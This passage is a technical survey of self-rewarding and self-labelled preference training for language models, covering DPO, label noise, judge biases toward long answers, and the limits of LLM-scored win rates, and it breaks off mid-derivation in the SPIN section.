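# Training Language Models on Their Own Preference Pairs: Methods, Label Noise and the Limits of Self-Improvement

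## Preference pairs, the training loop and what counts as an external teacher

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it answers a question by sampling a continuation from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to give more useful answers in a stage called post-training. Post-training commonly uses preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one marked "rejected". Training on a pair makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Originally, people marked the answers. In self-labelled training, the model writes both answers, marks them itself and trains on the result, and the updated model then repeats the process.

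Training a model on its own preference pairs is attractive partly because human annotation is expensive and hard to scale, as Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They add that the limits of human evaluators may cap models that developers want to exceed human ability. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had based their case for *Self-Rewarding Language Models* on the same concern, arguing that superhuman agents would need superhuman feedback. In a new or specialised field, people may not have written reference answers yet, and a model that could improve using only questions would not have to wait for them.

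### From a comparison to a loss

To train on comparisons one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

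where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. So the model expects labellers to err, mostly on close calls. It has no separate place for a labeller who reliably favours the longer answer; a fit to that labeller's choices simply records length as part of the reward.

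The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate network to estimate $r$ and then trains the policy (the model in its role as writer of answers) to earn high reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate network. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$, and $\beta>0$ for the strength of the penalty. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is then

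$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible answers, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. For one pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, it reads

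$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Each of the two terms in $m$ is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$: the score that the trained model gives an answer by having made it more or less likely than the reference does. The margin $m$ is the gap between the two scores. Training follows the gradient of the loss downhill, and that gradient is

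$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term directs the step towards a higher probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the step. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the opposite order to its label, and it shrinks towards zero as they increasingly favour the chosen answer.

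### One pair, worked through

Suppose we sample two answers to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", one ending in 408 (correct) and one ending in 398. The reference model gives the correct answer, including its working, a log-probability of −24 and the wrong one −18. Partway through training, the policy gives them −21 and −20. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the implicit rewards are $0.1\times(-21+24)=0.3$ for the correct answer and $0.1\times(-20+18)=-0.2$ for the wrong one.

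| State of the pair | Margin $m$ | Loss | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, either label | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Later, 408 marked chosen | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Later, 398 marked chosen (label flipped) | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

The policy still assigns the wrong answer about 2.7 times the probability of the correct one, although the margin is already positive. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, so a pair can appear partly learned while the model would still usually get the sum wrong.

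Flipping the label reverses the direction of the step and makes it larger by a factor of $e^{m}$, which is 1.6 here and would be 7.4 at a margin of 2. A mislabelled pair therefore produces the largest steps once the policy has learned the correct ordering from other pairs. On the first step, flipping the label doesn't change the step's size, because the policy and the reference are identical and every pair has a weight of one half.

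Suppose the same pair comes up many times with a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels flipped. The average push towards the correct answer is proportional to $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. With a flip rate of 20%, the push stays positive until it falls to zero at a margin of about 1.4. With a flip rate above 50%, it favours the wrong answer from the start. Errors that fall at random across pairs therefore slow learning and limit how large the margin becomes. But if the labels for some type of question are wrong nearly every time, the model learns the error, and an average flip rate over all questions can hide this.

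### The loop

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of the loop, in which the developers supply only a starting model and a set of unlabelled prompts. One round goes as follows.

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ.
2. The same model, under a different instruction, acts as judge. It reads each answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect", and the developers repeat the query several times per answer.
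3. An answer counts as positive if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, and as negative if the share of "incorrect" verdicts does. The rest drop out. With ten verdicts and a threshold of 0.8, an answer with three to seven "correct" verdicts is too uncertain to use.
4. A positive and a negative answer to the same prompt form a pair. A prompt whose answers all land on one side yields none.
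5. DPO training on the pairs produces a new model, which writes and judges the answers in the next round.

Asking the judge repeatedly averages out random variation in its answers but does not correct a mistake that it makes every time.

Published loops differ most in how they label answers. Yuan and colleagues had the model score each answer out of five and paired the highest with the lowest. In the formal loop that Fu and colleagues analyse, the reward of an answer is its log-probability under the current model, so the better answer is by definition the one the model already assigned a higher probability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a majority vote in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the most frequent final answer among the samples as correct and pair samples that reach it with samples that do not.

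Later rounds differ from the first in their reference model and their data. Fu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both reset the reference to the current model at every update, so each pair starts again at a margin of zero and the penalty covers only the distance from the previous model. Many small changes can add up to a large one, and no term in the loss measures the total. As *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) points out, one policy generates both the candidates and the signals that rank them, so every update also changes the candidates available to the next. Unlike a fixed human-labelled dataset, a self-labelled one changes as the model trains, and an early error can affect later rounds.

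### Rewards for a group of samples

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with a self-assigned reward, which uses no explicit pairs but is closely related to training on them. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to one question, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns the scores by majority vote, giving 1 to a sample whose final answer matches the most frequent one and 0 to the others. If five of eight samples agree, each of the five gets a normalized score of +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29, so the total is zero. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that,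 with scores of 0 and 1 and without the algorithm's clipping of large steps, the GRPO update is a positively weighted average of the same chosen-minus-rejected differences that appear in the DPO gradient. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a similar derivation. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection by cutting the group to two samples, in effect a single pair, and kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen. The weight on each difference depends on the margin in DPO and on how the group splits in GRPO. GRPO's weight is largest for an even split, where a majority vote is often least reliable. Findings about the direction of the update, including the effect of a wrong label, should therefore carry over between the two methods better than findings about its size.

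### What "without an external teacher" leaves out

Papers in this field often describe their loops as free of supervision, and they mean different things by it. Yuan and colleagues' model labelled its own pairs, but they first trained it on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and on 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings. They took new prompts from a separate, fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses no training data, not even prompts, but a separate reward model scores the answers. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has the model write its own problems from topic descriptors that the researchers chose by hand.

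| Condition | What it rules out | A loop that meets it, and something it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | People's verdicts on which answer is better | Qi and colleagues; starting models already tuned to follow instructions |
| No stronger model | Scores, answers or prompts from a more capable system | Zuo and colleagues; the questions of the benchmark itself |
| No answer key | Known solutions, program tests, proof checkers | Wang and colleagues; unlabelled questions from the target field |
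| No demonstrations | Model answers written by people for imitation | Zuo and colleagues, in runs from base models; a program that extracts one final answer per sample |
| No outside prompts | Questions from people or existing datasets | *On-Policy Self-Training*; hand-picked topics |

An external signal is information about which of two answers is better that does not come from the model being trained. Human labels, a stronger model's scores and an answer key all provide such information. A question alone is not an external signal, though it does indicate the kind of question the model will have to answer, and a contest problem is also guaranteed to have a single correct answer.

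Most published loops keep at least one of the inputs in the table, and some of these inputs enter indirectly. An instruction-tuned starting model gets part of its standard for a good answer from its earlier tuning. Inputs that enter through the choice of when to stop are easier to overlook. A developer who picks the best round by checking accuracy on labelled questions has used an answer key, even if no training pair used it. *On-Policy Self-Training* lists label-free stopping criteria among the directions for future work.

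### Why the loop looks impossible

If the model supplies the answers and the labels, nothing that enters the loop bears on which answers are good. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, turn this worry into an inequality. Let $X$ stand for the task, including whatever makes an answer right, and $Z_t$ for the model after round $t$. Write $I(X;Z_t)$ for their mutual information, the amount that knowing the model would reduce one's uncertainty about the task. If the training data for the next round come only from $Z_t$ and random numbers, then

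$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t).$$

This is the data-processing inequality, the standard result that no computation on data can add information about its source. An external signal $S$ raises the ceiling by $I(X;S\mid Z_t)$, the information in $S$ that the model lacks.

Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as external because it does not change along with the policy. This classification needs care when the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, which can restore what later rounds have lost but cannot add anything beyond what the starting model held. They also report repeatedly training a judge on its own earlier verdicts. The answers under review stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. They give no figures, so the case illustrates how a closed loop can drift but not how often this happens.

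Their stronger conclusion, that synthetic data improves a model only when an external signal is present, does not follow from the inequality if "improves" means giving more correct answers. The inequality limits information, not accuracy. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, giving the right answer in 60% of its samples on 70 of them and in 40% on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 54%. Training it until it always gives the answer it already favoured raises its accuracy to 70% without adding any information about the questions. Accuracy on the 30 questions where it favoured the wrong answer falls from 40% to zero. Another round of training changes nothing, because the model's samples for each question now all give the same answer and can't form preference pairs.

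Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe this more generally as "hidden knowledge". A model may be able to recognise a good answer that it rarely produces, and training can make that answer easy to produce, which they call sharpening. On this account the gain is computational, and it depends on the model's preferences among its own answers being right more often than a typical sample is. More effort on labelling does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues analyse the case of majority votes between two possible answers. If the model is right in 40% of samples, their bound implies that a vote over 65 samples picks the wrong answer at least 73% of the time, and the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of votes grows.

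## Trials in which the model judges its own answers

Whether a model improves by training on its own preference labels depends on how well it ranks its own answers. Developers have tried several ways to get these rankings. The most direct is to give the model an answer and a marking scheme and ask for a score.

### Scores out of five

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues built the loop that most later work uses as its baseline. They started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained only to continue text, and first gave it supervised training on demonstrations and judging examples. They built both sets from Open Assistant, a dataset in which people had ranked several answers to each prompt. A model trained on the demonstrations alone wrote the judging examples, giving a justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers used the human rankings only to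 filter these examples.

The marking scheme gives an answer one point each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, clear organisation in the manner of an assistant, and expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. With this scheme, the model trained on demonstrations alone agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% with a different five-point scheme that described levels of quality as multiple-choice options. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects many pairs in which both answers got the same score.

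In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times. The developers averaged the scores, labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, dropped prompts where the two tied, and trained with DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The paper reports three iterations because it counts the supervised training as the first. In a related experiment, adding only high-scoring answers did not help, so the contrast within a pair seems to matter.

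| Measure | After supervised training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems with known answers) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

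AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 everyday requests. A GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answer to each request with one written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. MT-Bench also uses GPT-4, which scores answers in multi-turn conversations.

The win rate doubled in two rounds, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts blind and preferred the later models by a growing margin. This makes it less likely that the gain is a quirk of GPT-4's judgments, though people may favour longer answers too.

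The judge's improvement attracted the most interest because a judge that improves with the policy could supply better labels each round. Most of the improvement came from human data, in the form of judging examples that raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-labelled rounds added three points. Other measures of the judge moved unevenly. For example, the share of its perfect scores that went to the answer people ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%.

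Maths performance hardly improved. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their prompts contained little maths and that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers. It too begins with supervised training, which teaches the model to judge using examples that the developers collected by tree search, filtered and annotated.

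### Training the judge as well

In the original loop, the model trains only on answers, so its judging changes only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the loop's rapid saturation to this. As the model's answers improve, more of them score close to five out of five, and the model has to separate similar answers on a scale with few steps. Unless its judging improves too, more of the labels will reflect chance variation in the scores or a bias such as favouring longer answers.

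The proposed remedy gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of the same answer. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that was already instruction-tuned. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one eleven times. The developers picked the answer whose scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it, and had the meta-judge compare its judgements two at a time, in both orders. They converted the wins into ratings, as in chess, and marked the highest-rated judgement as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected. They then used DPO to train the model on both the judgement pairs and pairs of answers.

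The developers also changed how they selected pairs, to keep answers from getting longer. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. If scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho=0.4$, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 4.2. A rule like this adds a small external signal, because the preference for brevity comes from the developers, not the model.

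A comparison run used the same starting model and length rule but no judge training. The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning they estimate the win rate if both models' answers were equally long.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, judge not trained | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Win rate, judge trained in rounds 1 and 2 | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
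| Agreement with humans, judge not trained | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Agreement with humans, judge trained in rounds 1 and 2 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The run with judge training finished four points ahead of the run without it, whose score barely changed in the last round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with an uncertainty of about two points.

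It is less clear that a better judge caused the difference. The trained judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2, the last round that included judgement pairs, and then returned to where it had started. The untrained judge ended slightly below its starting point. When the two final judges picked the best and worst of the starting model's answers, GPT-4 agreed with them almost equally often, 64.5% and 64.4% of the time. The runs also differed in how long they trained. In round 2, the developers kept the model from the fourth pass over the data in one run and from the first pass in the other.

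Judge training stopped after two rounds, by which time the meta-judge had developed strong biases. At first it preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons, but after one round of training it did so in 98%. When two judgements gave the same score, the rate at which it chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned from these verdicts, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, leaving even less room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge's verdicts need to be as accurate as the judge's, but no step in the loop checks them.

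The remaining external inputs are the judging examples based on human rankings, 20,000 prompts from Llama 2-Chat 70B, the starting model's instruction tuning, and values of $\rho$ that the developers set separately for each round. When an outside judge, the much larger reward model Starling-RM-34B, picked the answer pairs instead, the first round ended at 24.6%, below the starting figure. The developers suspect that this model favoured long answers.

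### Labels from the implicit reward

A model trained with DPO can also score answers without a marking scheme, using the implicit reward that Rafailov and colleagues derived. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this reward to label the next round's pairs, a method they call DICE.

Let $\pi_{t-1}$ be the current policy and $\pi_{t-2}$ the reference model from its last round of training. The policy writes $K$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to one prompt. Since $\beta$ is positive, it does not affect their order, and ranking them by implicit reward gives the label rule

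$$y_w=\arg\max_{y_k}\,\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y_k\mid x)},\qquad y_l=\arg\min_{y_k}\,\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y_k\mid x)}.$$

The chosen answer is the one whose probability rose by the largest factor in the last round of training. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the implicit rewards were 0.3 for the correct answer, 408, and −0.2 for 398, so this rule marks 408 as chosen. A rule based on plain probability, like the one Fu and colleagues analyse, would mark 398 as chosen, because the policy still gives it the higher probability. Ties almost never occur because the score is continuous.

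The rule extends a change already under way. Suppose that training found the best policy for this reward, with $\pi_{t-1}$ as the new reference and the same $\beta$. Substituting the reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\log\pi_t-\log\pi_{t-1}=\log\pi_{t-1}-\log\pi_{t-2}+\text{constant},$$

where the constant depends only on the prompt. The new round would repeat the previous round's step in log-probability. Actual training is short and uses only the top and bottom answers, so it won't follow this formula exactly. But the formula indicates where a gain could come from. The original pairs taught the model a preference, and the loop applies it to answers that those pairs did not contain. If the original pairs also taught it to favour length, the loop applies that as well.

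Length was a large problem in practice, because labeling by the rule alone made chosen answers on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty, $\alpha$ times the answer's length, from each reward before ranking. They searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference in length closest to zero, and $\alpha=0.023$ reduced it to −21 characters. One round raised Zephyr-7B's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 13.3% without the penalty and to 18.9% with it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. Nearly all of the length-controlled gain therefore depended on setting the penalty well.

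The second addition is replay, which takes a share $\gamma$ of each round's training pairs from the dataset used for the model's original DPO training, to keep errors in the implicit reward from overwriting what the model learned there. Chen and colleagues call these pairs human preference data, but they come from UltraFeedback, whose creators describe it as a collection of AI feedback. The external signal in the replayed pairs therefore comes mainly from another AI system. Replay helped less than the length penalty. The best share of replayed pairs was half for Zephyr, which gained 1.8 points over no replay, and a tenth for a Llama-3-8B model, which gained 0.6 points.

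With both additions, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose to 19.0% after one round and 20.7% after two. The Llama model's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. Chen and colleagues also prompted the same models for scores out of five without first teaching them to judge, and after two rounds Zephyr reached 14.1% and Llama 21.8%. They then compared labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward's labels matched on 69.8% of the pairs, and those of a separate reward model trained on the same data matched on 62.4%. Because such labels can be wrong, methods such as Spread Preference Annotation and CREAM add safeguards.

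DICE needs a model that has already been trained on preference pairs from another source, and it takes its prompts from the same dataset as those pairs. The implicit reward is uninformative without a good first round of this training, and Chen and colleagues warn that later training can then collapse.

A DPO-trained judge can score an answer in two ways, by answering a judging prompt or through its implicit reward, and the two scores may disagree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) presents a method based on making them consistent. Its baselines use labels from each scoring method separately for three rounds of DPO, after supervised training that includes 2,000 judging examples.

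### The probability of a "Yes"

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, which stands for Implicit Preference Optimization, kept the judging prompt but dropped the score. They ask the model whether an answer is correct or suitable and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first word. The answer's score is

$$p'_{\text{yes}}=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The model writes four answers per prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest scores form the pair. In one example, a working program for Fibonacci numbers gets 0.67 and a faulty one gets 0.35. These scores allow even small models that cannot follow a long marking scheme to make fine distinctions.

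Garg and colleagues first tested the judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Mistral-7B-Instruct picked the better answer in 78% of pairs with the new method and in 17% with scores out of five. They report that the model often gave both answers the same score, and accuracy so far below 50% suggests that ties count as errors. The 17% therefore doesn't mean that the model usually scored the worse answer higher. A training loop discards tied pairs, so ties reduce the amount of training data but don't add wrong labels.

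RewardBench also uses the same pairs for every model, so it does not measure how well a model judges its own samples. Some of the results are hard to explain as differences in the ability to recognise a correct answer. A one-billion-parameter Llama model got 88% of the maths pairs right, while a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model got 56%. Garg and colleagues write that larger models consistently did better, but the Llama models they tested averaged 71% at one billion parameters, 77% at three billion and 69% at eight billion.

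They then ran one round of DPO on 4,000 prompts. Mistral's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.8% to 54.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 53.5%, but its five listed scores average 50.8%.) The average was 53.1% with labels from Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, and 48.0% with labels from scores out of five. More than half of Mistral's gain came from AlpacaEval, where its win rate rose from 68.0% to 78.2%.

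For the one-billion-parameter Llama, the average rose from 7.8% to 13.2%, almost entirely because of one set of science questions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, was 3.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so part of its gain may come from learning the expected format. Each result comes from a single run on 500 questions per benchmark.

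The method uses several outside inputs, although Garg and colleagues describe it as free of external supervision. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a separate classifier sorted them into chat, code, maths and safety, and an automated search picked the most effective judging prompt for each category. The small Llama also trained on Dolly, a set of written demonstrations, before the round began.

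### Self-made prompts

Garg and colleagues used outside prompts because their smaller base models could not write good ones. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, had instruction-tuned models write the prompts as well. Their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), gives the model a short description of a person and asks it for one question that person might ask. The model writes two answers, then compares them side by side and picks the better one using a template with four criteria. Comparing the answers directly avoids equal scores.

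SAO trains with a different loss from DPO, called SimPO. It has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer must win (unrelated to the replay share in DICE). Yin and colleagues set $\gamma=3$, so a pair whose two answers score equally gets a gradient weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 in DPO. With the same 10,000 pairs and labels, SimPO raised the win rate of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, from 39% to 74% and DPO raised it to 50%, so the choice of loss made a 24-point difference. These win rates and the comparisons that follow are from AlpacaEval 2, with another language model, Qwen2-72B, as the scorer.

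The personas helped mainly by making the prompts more varied. Removing them raised the share of repeated prompts from 0.7% to 46% and lowered the win rate from 72.3% to 62.5%. Prompts from UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 55.8%. Yin and colleagues think those prompts include maths and reasoning problems that the model struggles to answer correctly.

They also replaced the self-assigned labels with labels from other sources:

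| Source of the labels | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Random choice | 8.8% | not reported |
| Always the shorter answer | 3.3% | not reported |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 41.4% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| The model itself | 74.0% | 70.3% |

Random labels severely hurt performance, so training on the model's own text does not by itself explain the gains. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model judges its own answers better than GPT-4o does. The length-controlled figures support a weaker version of this claim, since labels from GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than the model's own. A rule that always picks the longer answer would have been a useful control to show how much of the win rate a preference for length alone could produce.

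Another experiment varied which model wrote the answers and which judged them. With Gemma as judge, the trained model scored about 73% whether Gemma or Llama-3-8B had written the answers. With Llama as judge, it scored about 34% in both cases, below the untrained model. Yet when Llama trained on its own labels, its win rate rose from 22.6% to 39.0%, as scored by GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that is too weak to improve one model may therefore still improve another.

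SAO comes closer than the other methods to having no external inputs. Its remaining ones are the written judging template, the starting model's instruction tuning, and the personas, which Yin and colleagues sampled from Persona-Hub, a collection built from web text. The instruction tuning probably matters a great deal, since it had already taught the model a standard for good answers.

### What the win rates measure

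Nearly all the gains in these trials are in win rates scored by a language model, and they shrink when the scoring adjusts for answer length. The figures below use GPT-4 models as scorers and are measured from the start of self-labelled training.

| Run | Rounds | Change in win rate (points) | Change in length-controlled win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 2 | +10.5 | not reported |
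| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | +14.4 | +14.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 2 | +9.5 | +8.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 2 | +15.5 | +9.4 |
| Yin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | +16.4 | +10.4 |
| Yin and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 1 | +27.9 | +18.1 |

The gap between gains in the plain and length-controlled win rates is widest where the developers did least to control length. Yin and colleagues had three more language models score Gemma's answers, to rule out that the result was specific to one scorer. With these scorers, the plain win rate rose by 27 to 33 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 4, 6 and 11 points. A second round of training, on another batch of self-generated pairs, raised the plain win rate from 74% to 86% but the length-controlled rate only from 70% to 74%.

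Controlling for length does not control for other features of style. The judge used in training and the benchmark's scorer are both language models, and if both give higher scores to the same tone or layout, training the policy to score well with one will also raise its score with the other. Adding more scorers of the same kind would not reveal this shared bias. Among these trials, only Yuan and colleagues had people compare the trained models' answers, and those people were the developers.

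Benchmarks with known answers provide an independent check, and scores on them hardly changed. Gemma's average over six of these benchmarks rose from 74.3% to 74.4%, although its GSM8K score fell from 82.3% to 80.3%. The trials support the claim that a model can learn to write answers that a language model prefers without losing much elsewhere, but they give little evidence that it learns to solve problems it could not solve before.

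Differences of one or two points between rounds could be chance, since Yin and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for a win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Developers can also unintentionally favour their own method by tuning it on the benchmark they report. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the replay share by their AlpacaEval 2 results, then checked the replay share on Arena-Hard, where the same values were best or tied for best.

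Few of the trials ran long enough to show where the gains stop. Garg and colleagues trained for one round, and Yuan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues stopped after two, while the scores were still rising. Chen and colleagues ran a third round, reported in an appendix. In that round, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate fell from 20.7% to 14.0% and the Llama model's from 27.6% to 20.6%, so both ended below their first-round scores. The Llama run with prompted scores also fell, from 21.8% to 16.9%, below its starting point. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts each round was partly to blame. Temporal Self-Rewarding, a later variant, addresses a different problem, the shrinking difference between chosen and rejected answers.

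## Trials in which the order of a pair follows from how the answers were made or how often they agree

When a judge scores answers, its biases, such as a preference for long answers, carry over into the labels. In another group of methods, developers avoid scores by setting a rule in advance for which of two answers counts as better, based on who wrote each one, which instruction produced it, whether it is a first or second draft, or how many other samples agree with it. These labels are easy to produce, but each rule depends on an assumption about where good answers come from. Where that assumption fails, the rule labels the worse answer as better.

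### A demonstration against the model's own answer

An early example is SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It needs a dataset of prompts with demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. In each round, the model writes its own answer to every prompt. SPIN pairs this answer with the demonstration and marks the demonstration as chosen and the model's answer as rejected.

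Training then uses the DPO loss. The demonstration $y$ is the chosen answer, the model's own answer $y'$ is the rejected one, the model at the start of the round, $\pi_t$, is the reference, and $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$. The loss for a pair with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m}) = -\log\sigma(m)$.

In one pair from the paper, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration declines to give current figures and names buses as the traditional favourite. The model's answer is that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, and the rule labels it as rejected. After one round, the model answers without percentages. This removes figures that look invented, but the rule labels answers regardless of whether they are accurate. Driving is the most common way to commute in most English cities outside London, so the rejected answer may have ranked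 the ways of travelling correctly.

The training signal vanishes once the model writes answers with the same probabilities as the source of the demonstrations. At that point $y$ and $y'$ are two draws from one distribution, and every pair is as likely to turn up in the opposite order. Any new model would therefore see margins of $m$ and $-m$ equally often, with an average loss of

$$\tfrac12\left[\log(1+e^{-m})+\log(1+e^{m})\right]\ge\log 2.$$

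The two sides are equal only at $m=0$, which is where the current model already stands on every pair, so no change can lower the average loss. In effect, half the labels are wrong and the pushes from different pairs cancel. Chen, Deng and colleagues also prove a converse: as long as the two distributions differ, there is some $\lambda$ for which training can still lower the loss. They derive the ideal update as well,

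$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

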